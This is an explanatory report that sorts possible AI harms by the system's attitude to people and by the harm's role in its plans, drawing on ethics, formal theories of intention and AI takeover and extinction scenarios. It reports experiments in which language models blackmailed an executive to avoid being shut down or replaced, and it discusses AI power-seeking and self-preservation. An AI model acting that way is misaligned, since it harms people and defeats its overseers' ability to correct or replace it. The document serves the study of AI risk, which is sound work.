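# Malice, indifference and misguided benevolence: classifying AI danger by attitude or by the role of harm

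## Two ways to classify harm from an AI

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence system whose goals or behaviour differ from what people intended or would want. Writers on AI risk describe the harm such a system might do in two ways. The first is by the system's attitude to people, which may be hostile, indifferent, or well-meaning but wrong about what is good for them. The second is by the role of the harm in the system's plans, where it may be a goal, a means to a goal, or a side effect. Writers often use both descriptions in the same sentence, as if they were the same.

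There are two ways to classify the harm in the following imagined disaster, adapted from an example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. A company puts a very capable AI in charge of its factories and gives it one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes control of more and more land and paves over farms to build factories, and millions of people starve. The first way is by the AI's attitude toward the victims, which was indifference. It bore them no ill will, but it didn't value their lives either. The second is by the role the famine played in the AI's plan. The famine did nothing to advance the plan, because the factories needed only the land, and production would have gone just as well if everyone had found food elsewhere.

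The attitude scheme generalises the first account. It classifies AI harm by how the system values human welfare. A malicious system values harm to people as an end in itself. An indifferent system gives people's welfare no weight in itself. A system with misguided benevolence gives positive weight to people's good as it conceives it, but it has a faulty conception of that good, has faulty beliefs, or lacks respect for consent.

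The role scheme classifies the same harm by its place in the system's plan. The harm is an end if the system values it for its own sake, a means if the system pursues it to achieve something else, and a by-product, foreseen or not, if the system neither values nor needs it. The famine is a case of indifference under the attitude scheme and a by-product under the role scheme. If the system had killed the farmers to stop them from switching it off, its attitude would still be indifference, but the deaths would be a means.

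### Final and instrumental goals

Both schemes depend on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sake. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal, as most people pursue money. Two claims about these goals explain why some people expect harm from an AI that bears no malice toward people.

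The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In that sense, a brilliant planner could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the fear of superintelligence rests on a broader notion, intelligence like the human kind but more of it, and that an agent with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. This objection counts against predictions about which goals a very capable system will end up with. It is weaker against a classification, which requires only that capable systems could differ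 in what they value.

The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include acquiring resources and self-preservation, since an agent that still exists later can do more for its goal. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. If it wants exactly 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to keep checking that it really has 32, as long as checking doesn't sacrifice anything else it values. An agent pursuing these goals could endanger people, because they are made of matter it could use and might interfere with it.

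How much follows from this is in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the law matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's final goals without serving the whole set. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but concludes that it may have little predictive value unless one already knows something about the agent's final goals or the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. So whether a system will commit a harmful act depends not only on how useful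 the act is to it but also on what else it values, including whether it values people's welfare.

### What "attitude" means for a machine

A person's attitude usually combines a feeling, a settled preference and a way of behaving. A machine can have one of these without the others, and the attitude scheme requires one of them.

Feeling is the most contested part of an AI's attitude. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) recounts that steering these representations, which means artificially strengthening or weakening them, changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) replies that representing the concept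 of an emotion is not the same as having one. On that view, a working emotion reorganises how a creature processes things, for instance by narrowing attention or speeding up decisions, and the study did not show this in Claude. A classification of harm should not have to wait for this dispute to be settled, because the paperclip system causes the same famine whether or not it has an inner life.

Behaviour is easier to observe, but it can mislead. Bostrom describes an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, in a situation where promoting human welfare happens to be the best way of getting more decimals. The agent helps people until it expects to get more decimals by destroying humanity. Language models raise a milder version of the problem. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible,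 and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sound moral reasons. Its answer is some evidence of what such a model would do, but it gave up nothing by refusing in a chat, and an agent that merely knew what people wanted to hear could give the same answer.

This report therefore adopts the preference reading, meaning what the system would give up for what across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that have not yet arisen. This reading does not make preference a hidden object behind behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes philosophical views on which having a desire consists in a whole pattern of dispositions to act, or in behaving in a way that makes sense as rational given that desire. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that attempts to read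 beliefs and desires off a model's internal workings are too fragile unless behaviour anchors them. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act.

Current AI systems may not have preferences stable enough for the attitude scheme. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) notes that a language model may respond inconsistently to different users or differently worded prompts, which is evidence against its having real beliefs and desires. A model that protects people under one prompt and sacrifices them under another may have no single attitude to classify. The scheme suits a coherent agent best, and applying it to a chatbot takes more caution than applying it to the imagined factory manager.

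### The welfare weight

A small model makes the preference reading exact. Let U be the total value that the system places on an outcome, W the level of human welfare in it, and G the value of everything else the system cares about for its own sake. Then

U = G + aW

where the number a is the welfare weight. When a is below zero, the system counts a loss of human welfare as a gain, which is malice. When a is zero, welfare makes no difference of its own, which is indifference. Misguided benevolence has a above zero, but the system applies the weight to a faulty version of welfare, W′, so that U = G + aW′. If W′ measures only pleasant sensations, for example, drugging everyone may score very well.

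The system prefers an action to doing nothing whenever the action raises U, which happens when the change in G plus a times the change in W is greater than zero. Suppose that paving the farms adds 5 units to G and causes a famine that takes 1,000 units from W. If a is zero, the system paves the farms, and it would do so even for a gain of a thousandth of a unit. If a is −0.01, the famine itself adds 10 units to U, so the system would starve people even if doing so reduced its paperclip production, as long as G fell by less than 10 units. If a is 0.01, the famine subtracts 10 units from U, which outweighs the gain of 5, so the system leaves the farms alone.

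The size of the weight a depends on the units chosen for G and W, so it means nothing by itself. Malice and indifference differ in the sign of a, which is the same in any units. The weight covers only what the system values for its own sake. If a factory manager keeps its workers healthy because sick workers make fewer paperclips, a is still zero, since G already includes the benefit of healthy workers.

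The three categories leave out a system that cares about people, but not enough. Suppose a is 0.001 and the system has a perfectly accurate idea of welfare. The famine now counts as a loss of 1 unit and the factories as a gain of 5, so it paves the farms. This system is not malicious or strictly indifferent, and it has made no mistake about what is good for people. Thorstad names two ways a system can go wrong like this. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives much too little disvalue to the disempowerment of humanity, which corresponds to an a that is too small. In "rapid swamping", the achievable gains in some other goal outweigh that disvalue, which corresponds to a change in G too big for aW to offset. Thorstad doubts that anyone will build and deploy agents so badly misaligned, and other writers disagree about whether a slight positive weight would be enough to keep people alive.

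### Where the two schemes come from

The division of AI danger into malice, indifference and misguided benevolence has no single author or settled name. Its parts come from separate arguments, most of them against the idea that a dangerous machine must be hateful.

The best-known of these corrections comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a draft dated 31 August 2006, adding that people are made of atoms which it can use for something else. Oxford University Press published the text as a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The passage is about an AI with molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, which could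 rearrange the matter of the solar system without robot armies or blackmail. Yudkowsky's sentence first describes the AI's attitude and then the role of the harm, which is a means because the AI has a use for the atoms.

Later versions combine attitude and role in different ways. Caplan (2016) quotes Yudkowsky making the same point under the heading of instrumental convergence, where keeping people alive is an opportunity cost to a paperclip maximiser. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book on the subject with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A broader version from Yudkowsky pairs indifference with more than one role for harm. According to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, he said on the podcast *Hard Fork* in September 2025 that something very powerful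 and indifferent to you tends to wipe you out "on purpose or as a side effect".

Concern about benevolent machines is just as old. In *Two draft papers*, an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) answered a complaint from Bill Hibbard, whose 2001 proposal the chapter had criticised. Hibbard had suggested hard-wiring superintelligent machines to value expressions of human happiness. Such expressions are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for happiness, and a machine can produce them without making anyone happy.

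In *The Singularity Controversy*, written for policy makers, Eden (2016) concludes that the risks of AI arise from "indifference, *not* malevolence". Eden dismisses the killer robots of the *Terminator* films as fantasy and compares advanced AI to humanity's treatment of other species. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and they destroy anthills when they build motorways. Eden treats both as indifference, although the farmer needs the pigs and the road builder has no use for the ants. Eden also warns of a well-meaning superintelligence that decides people would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs, and calls this a subtler kind of indifference that comes from ignorance of core human values such as freedom and autonomy. On the welfare-weight model, that classification is wrong, because a system that drugs people for their own good has a positive weight and a bad W′,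 so telling it to care more would make matters worse.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to the full triad of malice, indifference and misguided benevolence. They mainly classify risks by how powerful the AI is and whose agency is at fault, but for an AI that has already taken over the world they list the failures of non-aligned and presumably benevolent systems separately. One row of their summary table places a paperclip maximiser, a "smile maximizer" that fills the universe with smiley faces, and an "evil AI" side by side. These don't match the triad exactly, because the table puts the evil AI under systems aligned with malevolent humans, so the ill will comes from its makers. Their list for non-aligned systems nearly divides failures by the role of harm. It includes an AI that ignores humanity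 and shades the Earth with its engineering around the Sun, one that kills people for resources, and one whose programmers gave it the goal of killing or torturing people.

The role scheme has less precedent. Müller and Cannon write that an AI might pursue goals that lead to human extinction "either by design or as a side-effect", which separates by-products from other harms but groups ends and means together under "design". Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) use a similar distinction in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of 1,612 risks drawn from 65 earlier classifications. They count a risk as intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and as unintentional when it is an unexpected one. If the paperclip system foresaw the famine, the famine would be intentional under their rule but still a by-product under the role scheme, because the system had no use for it.

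This history leaves open whether the two schemes are independent, so that any attitude can go with any role, or whether a system's attitude determines some of the roles that harm can play in its plans. It also leaves open which cases each scheme classifies badly.

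## Harm as an end, a means or a by-product

The role of a harm depends on what the agent would do if the facts were different. Harm is an end if the agent would still seek it when it led to nothing else. It is a means if the agent would change its plan once the harm no longer helped achieve its goal. It is a by-product if the agent would keep the same plan even if the plan did not cause the harm. By these tests, the paperclip famine is a by-product, and killing farmers to stop them from switching the system off is a means.

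A harm can meet more than one of these conditions, so the test for ends has to come first. Take the malicious version of the system from the welfare-weight model, which gains 5 units from the factories and 10 from the famine. The famine is an end, because the system would starve people even if doing so produced no paperclips. But the system would also pave the farms for the paperclips alone, so testing for by-products first would misclassify the famine as one. A harm can also be both an end and a means, as when a torturer enjoys causing pain and uses it to get information.

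### Formal definitions of intention

Computer scientists have put similar questions into mathematical form to define what an agent intends. An agent intends its ends and means but not its by-products, so a definition of intention separates by-products from ends and means.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the rule that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided the outcome were guaranteed under that action too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. The car's destruction is an unintended side effect, since he would still light the fire even if the car were going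 to be destroyed regardless. Lawyers would call this kind of intent direct. Indirect intent is a wider category that also includes side effects the agent is almost certain to cause.

The simple rule fails when an agent has several reasons and each would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine that Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Taken one at a time, neither death seems intended. Both papers' definitions avoid this problem by using the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's motive if they came about anyway. For Louis, that set contains both deaths. Requiring the smallest set excludes irrelevant effects,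 such as the newsletter a charity sends its donors.

In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. Leaving aside some detail about chance, Y is the agent's reason for choosing π over π′ if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent actually does. The right side is what the agent could expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in Y for free.

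In the famine case, paving the farms adds 5 units to G and takes 1,000 from W, compared with leaving them alone. The table gives the total value U for three welfare weights.

| Welfare weight a | Pave the farms | Leave them, factory output guaranteed | Leave them, famine guaranteed | Leave them, both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifference) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| −0.01 (malice) | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
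| 0.001 (cares too little) | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The indifferent system and the system that cares too little would have no reason to pave if they got the factory output anyway, so they do not intend the famine. The malicious system would give up the plan only if it got both the output and the famine anyway, so the famine is part of its reason for acting.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. Earlier researchers had found the same condition for instrumental goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off, provided that each step helps it deliver the coffee. Alice's car lies on no such path, because nothing Bob wants depends on it. Lying on a path is not sufficient, however. A famine lowers the utility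 of a system that cares about people, so there is a path from the famine to the system's utility, but the system still doesn't intend the famine.

Neither definition separates ends from means. To separate them, one also has to ask whether the agent would still want the outcome if it had no consequences.

The agent's beliefs also matter. In an old philosophical example that both papers discuss, a man driving to murder his uncle gets so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Although he wanted his uncle dead, he did not intend this death. Similarly, an AI that did not know the fields fed anyone would cause the famine without foreseeing it, and an observer who knew more than the AI could easily conclude, wrongly, that it caused the famine on purpose.

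The two papers disagree about which outcome an agent intends when its action could turn out several ways. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that the agent intends the best outcome it thinks possible. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation, because the surgeon intended the cure. Ward and colleagues object with the case of a video recommender that tries to maximise viewing time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule implies that the recommender intends only the best possible outcome, in which the user falls asleep with the app running, even though it cannot bring this about. Ward and colleagues avoid this by limiting intention to outcomes that the agent believes it can affect.

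### Looking for the role in behaviour

These definitions require knowing the agent's utility function, which nobody knows for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to an agent that other researchers had trained to play the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When those researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there.

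Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They told the model to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple". When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model first steered the conversation toward monkeys, as one would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" were a means to the goal.

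Ward and colleagues' test worked less well in another example, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user about explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The method works only if the observer can change the outcome without also changing the model's knowledge or goals.

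The best-known experiment on harm as a means is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several developers to work in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model handled a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. When the model was going to be replaced by a system with a different goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

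The comparison between conditions is better evidence of the role of the harm than these rates are. Lynch and colleagues varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the model faced replacement. Either the conflict or the threat of replacement could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. With neither, the models almost never blackmailed the executive, although they still had information about the affair. A model that had his humiliation as an end would have had the same opportunity in every condition. In the few exceptions, a model used blackmail to make him pursue its goal more strongly, so the harm was still a means.

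*Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) later reused the blackmail scenario with ten models and 66,600 samples. Averaged over models and conditions, the models used blackmail in 38.73% of runs. The rate fell to 1.21% when they could instead report their concerns through an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. An agent that treats harm only as a means to a result would behave this way, though the channel may also have reminded the models that blackmail was unacceptable.

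Critics of the original study call its scenarios contrived, and Lynch and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They deliberately closed off milder options and placed the threat and the compromising secret unusually close together. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. This problem affects the evidence about the role of harm less, because that evidence comes from comparing equally artificial scenarios. But a model completing a familiar plot might produce the same pattern, since blackmailers in fiction also want something. There is some evidence against that explanation, as Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested.

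### The doctrine of double effect

Moral philosophers have argued about means and by-products for centuries, mostly over the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if the aim is to stay alive and the force is not excessive. A traditional version sets four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the good must be great enough to justify the harm.

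The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten a government into surrender, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly, but the tactical bomber's attack may be permissible. The doctrine does not excuse every harmful side effect. For example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain.

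The doctrine is contested as a moral principle, but the role scheme needs only its distinction between means and side effects. One criticism threatens that distinction too. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower seems to have intended the death, while someone who does so to save five people seems only to have foreseen it. Yet the death is a side effect in both cases, because it helps neither plan. Witnesses to a disaster caused by an AI may likewise be so appalled by the outcome that they report the AI killed people on purpose. The role tests are therefore based on the plan, regardless of how appalling the outcome was.

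Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, reworks the doctrine of double effect to focus on the victim rather than the harm. He argues that a choice is harder to justify when the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. His reason is that the agent presumes the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

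Quinn also divides harmful means into two kinds. In opportunistic agency, the agent gains something from the victim's presence, as the terror bomber does. In eliminative agency, the agent removes a victim who is in the way. An opportunistic agent would be worse off if the victims had never existed, while an eliminative agent would have been spared some trouble. Ross discusses Jonathan Quong's 2009 argument that whether one may kill an innocent person who poses a threat depends on this distinction.

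An AI could harm people in order to use them, as a system that wanted their atoms would, or because they could get in its way. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an indifferent superintelligence would want to make people unable to build a rival superintelligence or interfere with it, as they might by detonating nuclear weapons near its infrastructure. Such a system would have no use for people, and would be content with an empty planet or with one whose inhabitants could not threaten it.

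A test that works when a system uses people can fail when it removes them. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) proposes that one effect is a mere side effect of achieving another if the second would still occur without the entities involved in the first. Without the people whose atoms the system wants, it would lose its material, so using them is a means. But the factory would still run without the farmers who might switch it off, so the test classifies killing them as a side effect, even though the system does it deliberately. The role tests avoid this mistake because they involve imagining that the harm is no longer useful while the victims are still there.

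### The atoms example and the problem of closeness

By the tests given so far, Yudkowsky's AI that has a use for people's atoms would dismantle people as a means, but their deaths would be a by-product. Suppose an indifferent system takes human bodies apart for their carbon. It would leave them alone if it found a better source, so it dismantles them only to get carbon. The deaths don't help it do that. It would go ahead in the same way if people could somehow survive the process, and it would still take the carbon if they had all died the day before.

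Few people would accept that description of being dismantled. Philosophers call the difficulty the problem of closeness, because the harm seems too close to the means to count as a side effect. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote Philippa Foot's example of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water rises and the people trapped behind him have dynamite. Foot thought it ridiculous for them to plead that they had wanted only to blow him into small pieces and not to kill him, but she admitted that it is hard to find a criterion for closeness. Jonathan Bennett raised the same difficulty with the example of a terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over.

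In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) describes a narrow conception of an intended means, which includes only what the agent believes is strictly necessary. If this conception is right, hardly any killing counts as intended, because a plan rarely depends on the victim's actual death.

The formal definitions have the same problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will hit five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the causal model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts it intends the collision but not the death. If one variable stands for both, that person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The definitions become awkward when applied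 to AI, because a system with a better model of the world would intend fewer deaths. A very capable system could presumably distinguish dismantling someone from that person's death.

Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, divides the main answers into three groups. The first widens what counts as intended. On one version, drawn from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, dismantling people and killing them are the same act under two descriptions, so a system that intends one intends the other. But this reasoning would also make harms that look like clear side effects count as intended, because diverting a trolley onto a man is also killing him, and paving the farms is also starving the people who depend on them.

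The philosopher William Fitzpatrick proposed a test based on whether one state of affairs constitutes another, instead of whether two acts are identical. Given how human bodies work, a crushed skull constitutes a death, whereas pulling a lever only causes one. On this view, the deaths in the atoms example are part of the means and the famine is still a side effect. That seems right, but it is hard to distinguish constituting from causing. If the system took only the iron from people's blood, it is unclear whether the loss of iron would constitute their deaths or cause them.

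The second family ties intention to what the agent believes and wants, so a bomber can intend to destroy a ball-bearing factory without intending to destroy the city's largest factory, even if they are the same building. Lawrence Masek proposes that an agent intends an effect if it is the agent's end, or if the agent believes it is part of the causal sequence that leads to the end. Masek argues that when someone pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it, the harm to him is part of that sequence. In the atoms example, the carbon becomes available because the body comes apart. Fitzpatrick finds Masek's notion of a causal chain rather vague, and this vagueness makes it hard to say whether the death is a step in the sequence or happens alongside it.

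The third answer is Quinn's proposal, which applies when a system deliberately involves people in something that harms them and gets what it wants through their involvement, whether or not it intends anyone's death. Fischer and colleagues object that this covers too much. In their counterexample, Jack lies to Sam to get him out of the library, so that he can ask Mary for a date without Sam listening. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way to the coffeehouse. Jack meets Quinn's condition, but he is nothing like a terror bomber. One could require the harm to come from exactly the aspect of the involvement that served the agent. This would exclude Jack's case, but the problem of closeness would return, because it would also exclude the bomber, who needed people only to appear dead.

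Quinn limits the principle to acts that would violate a right anyway. McMahan objects with a case that resembles the atoms example. A passer-by could save an accident victim with first aid, at a small risk to herself, but withholds it so that two friends can have his organs. She needs his organs but arguably not his death. If the victim had no right to be rescued, then under Quinn's principle her choice is no worse than declining to help because of the risk.

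McMahan's own version depends on what the agent believes. The agent must strictly intend some effect on a person. That effect must also be harmful in itself, or the agent must believe either that it is harmful under another description or that it will be enough to cause a significant harm or a high probability of one. Jack did not think a trip to the coffeehouse would kill Sam, so his lie does not make him responsible in this way for the death, but the system that takes people apart knows they will die. As a moral principle, McMahan's version needs exceptions for cases like a jury summons, which deliberately restricts someone's liberty. He therefore lets a moral duty or the victim's consent cancel the objection. A classification of harm does not need these exceptions, because they concern whether an act is wrong.

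McMahan's rule therefore suits the role scheme best. It counts the deaths in the atoms example as a means, and the famine as a by-product because the paperclip system intends to use the land but does not intend any effect on the people who eat what grows there. Still, in the atoms example the system needs the bodies and not the deaths, so a more easily obtained source of carbon would be enough to spare everyone.

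### Sorting human extinction by intent to kill

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by whether there was an intent to kill and, if so, whose it was. The first of their five classes covers omnicides without such intent. The other four cover intent by states, other institutions, individuals and an AI, in that order. A scenario that fits several classes goes into the first one it matches.

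In their unintentional scenario, robots come to dominate the economy, and it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than to grow food. Most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects. The paperclip famine happens in the same way, except that one system causes it instead of a whole economy.

Critch and Tsimerman's example of intent in an AI ends like the atoms example. After winning a war that killed much of humanity, AI systems build an economy that no longer needs people and begin to harvest living things, including humans, for building materials and fuel. Critch and Tsimerman count this as an intent to kill. Under the narrow conception of means, the systems intend only the harvest, so the classification fits better with Quinn's or McMahan's account.

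They also borrow a rule from homicide law, under which an intent to kill one person can transfer to others who die as a result. They count an omnicide as intentional if someone intends to kill part of the population and almost everyone dies as a result. In their scenario about states, governments program drone fleets to attack whenever an enemy crosses certain lines, and each automated counterattack sets off another until almost everyone is dead. Nobody planned deaths on that scale, and many of the victims might be bystanders whose deaths served no one's plan. The role scheme classes those bystanders' deaths as by-products, but the transferred-intent rule makes them part of an intentional omnicide.

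A civilian who starves because of the drone war could therefore be classed differently from one who starves because solar panels replaced the fields, although neither death was useful to anyone. The rule makes sense for assigning responsibility, since the governments set out to kill people, but it is less helpful for identifying the goals of the drones or their makers.

Critch had already sorted AI risks partly by intent in *TASRA* (2023), written with Stuart Russell. That taxonomy covers harm to society in general and does not explicitly address omnicide. One of its categories, willful indifference, covers AI creators who knowingly let their products cause widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something like profit. The category is named for the creators' attitude but defined by the role harm plays in their pursuit of other goals.

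Critch and Tsimerman classify whole events, whereas the role scheme classifies each harm, and one event can contain several kinds. Even in their unintentional scenario, machines kill violent protesters as pests, and these deaths are a means because the machines are removing obstacles. The famine that kills most of the other people is a by-product. It stays in the unintentional class under the transferred-intent rule because killing the protesters does not cause it.

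## Malice: harm valued for its own sake

A malicious system gives people's welfare a negative weight, so it would give up some progress on its other goals to make people worse off, even if nobody had wronged it and it had no rivals to beat. Several other motives can lead to the same acts, so identifying malice means ruling them out.

### Spite, revenge, rivalry and cruel language

Spite, in the narrow sense, concerns relative position. Let S be the agent's own standing and W the other party's welfare. A spiteful agent's utility includes a term such as s(S − W), where s is positive. As long as S stays fixed, a spiteful agent behaves just like a malicious one, because any loss to the other party raises its utility. The two differ when both parties lose the same amount. The gap doesn't change, so a spiteful agent gains nothing, but a malicious agent still values the other's loss.

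In revenge, the negative weight applies only to those the agent believes have done wrong. In rivalry, the weight is zero and the harm is a means, so a rival would be just as happy to win without hurting anyone. Cruelty of style is hostile language with no aim behind it. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that swore too much because it had learned from bad data.

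Writers use these words differently. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This definition covers malice, revenge and hatred of particular groups.

Economic games can help separate these motives because players must give up points to harm each other. In a game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a language model and a partner start with 100 points each, and each can give away 50 points, which double in value for the recipient. Suppose the model gives and the partner doesn't, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. It might do so out of revenge for the partner's failure to give, out of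 spite, to shrink the gap from 150 points to 126, or out of malice. If the partner had given too, both would have 150 points and the model would have no reason for revenge. If, in addition, the only option were to remove 30 points from both players, the gap wouldn't change, so spite would be no reason to choose it and malice would be the only one of the three motives left.

An experiment can fail to isolate malice even when nobody profits from the harm. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend up to 40p of their own money to reduce other people's bonuses, knowing that nobody would gain. But the targets had relied on a language model for their answers, and the researchers designed the experiment so that the main motive for spending would be to punish undeserved earnings. The spending was therefore probably closer to revenge than to malice.

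How common malice is among people depends on the definition. Macé and colleagues think that a general, unconditional preference for inflicting large harms on others is rare, but that a desire to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how much people value each other's payoffs, concludes that malice is "not rare" if it includes any preference for making others worse off. Both can be true, because many people may want a rival to earn a little less without wanting strangers to suffer.

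### Why hatred of people seems unlikely

Hatred of people is a specific goal. To have it, a system must represent people, track how well their lives are going, and aim to make them worse. Most possible goals, such as counting grains of sand, do not involve people. If goals and intelligence can vary independently, a capable system could have any possible goal, and very few possible goals involve malice.

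Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, repeats AI researcher Ben Goertzel's summary of this kind of reasoning. The summary begins with the premise that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. Goertzel's alternative to a friendly mind is one that ignores people and repurposes their molecules, so even this pessimistic premise implies indifference rather than malice. Özkural rejects the premise, arguing that nobody has explored the space of possible minds well enough to know the odds.

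Developers don't pick minds at random either, so the argument also needs a claim about training. They train their systems to be helpful, and almost none of them want a system that enjoys suffering. But a helpful system has to understand what is good and bad for people, and to be malicious, it would then only have to value the bad instead of the good. The argument from narrowness is therefore strong for a mind that never had a reason to model people, but weaker for one that has learned from human writing and ratings.

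Warnings about "malevolent" AI are often not about malice in this sense. Özkural's examples of malevolent acts include being indifferent to someone's suffering or death. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) write that an AI can be unfriendly just by being neutral to human needs, without being antagonistic to humanity.

### Malice by design

The most direct way for a malicious system to arise is for someone to build one. Yampolskiy considers a spontaneous robot rebellion probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. He considers a deliberately malevolent system the most dangerous kind, because a hostile designer can also include every other type of flaw. The objection that a danger is only an accidental side effect of a system's design does not apply when someone designs the system to be malicious.

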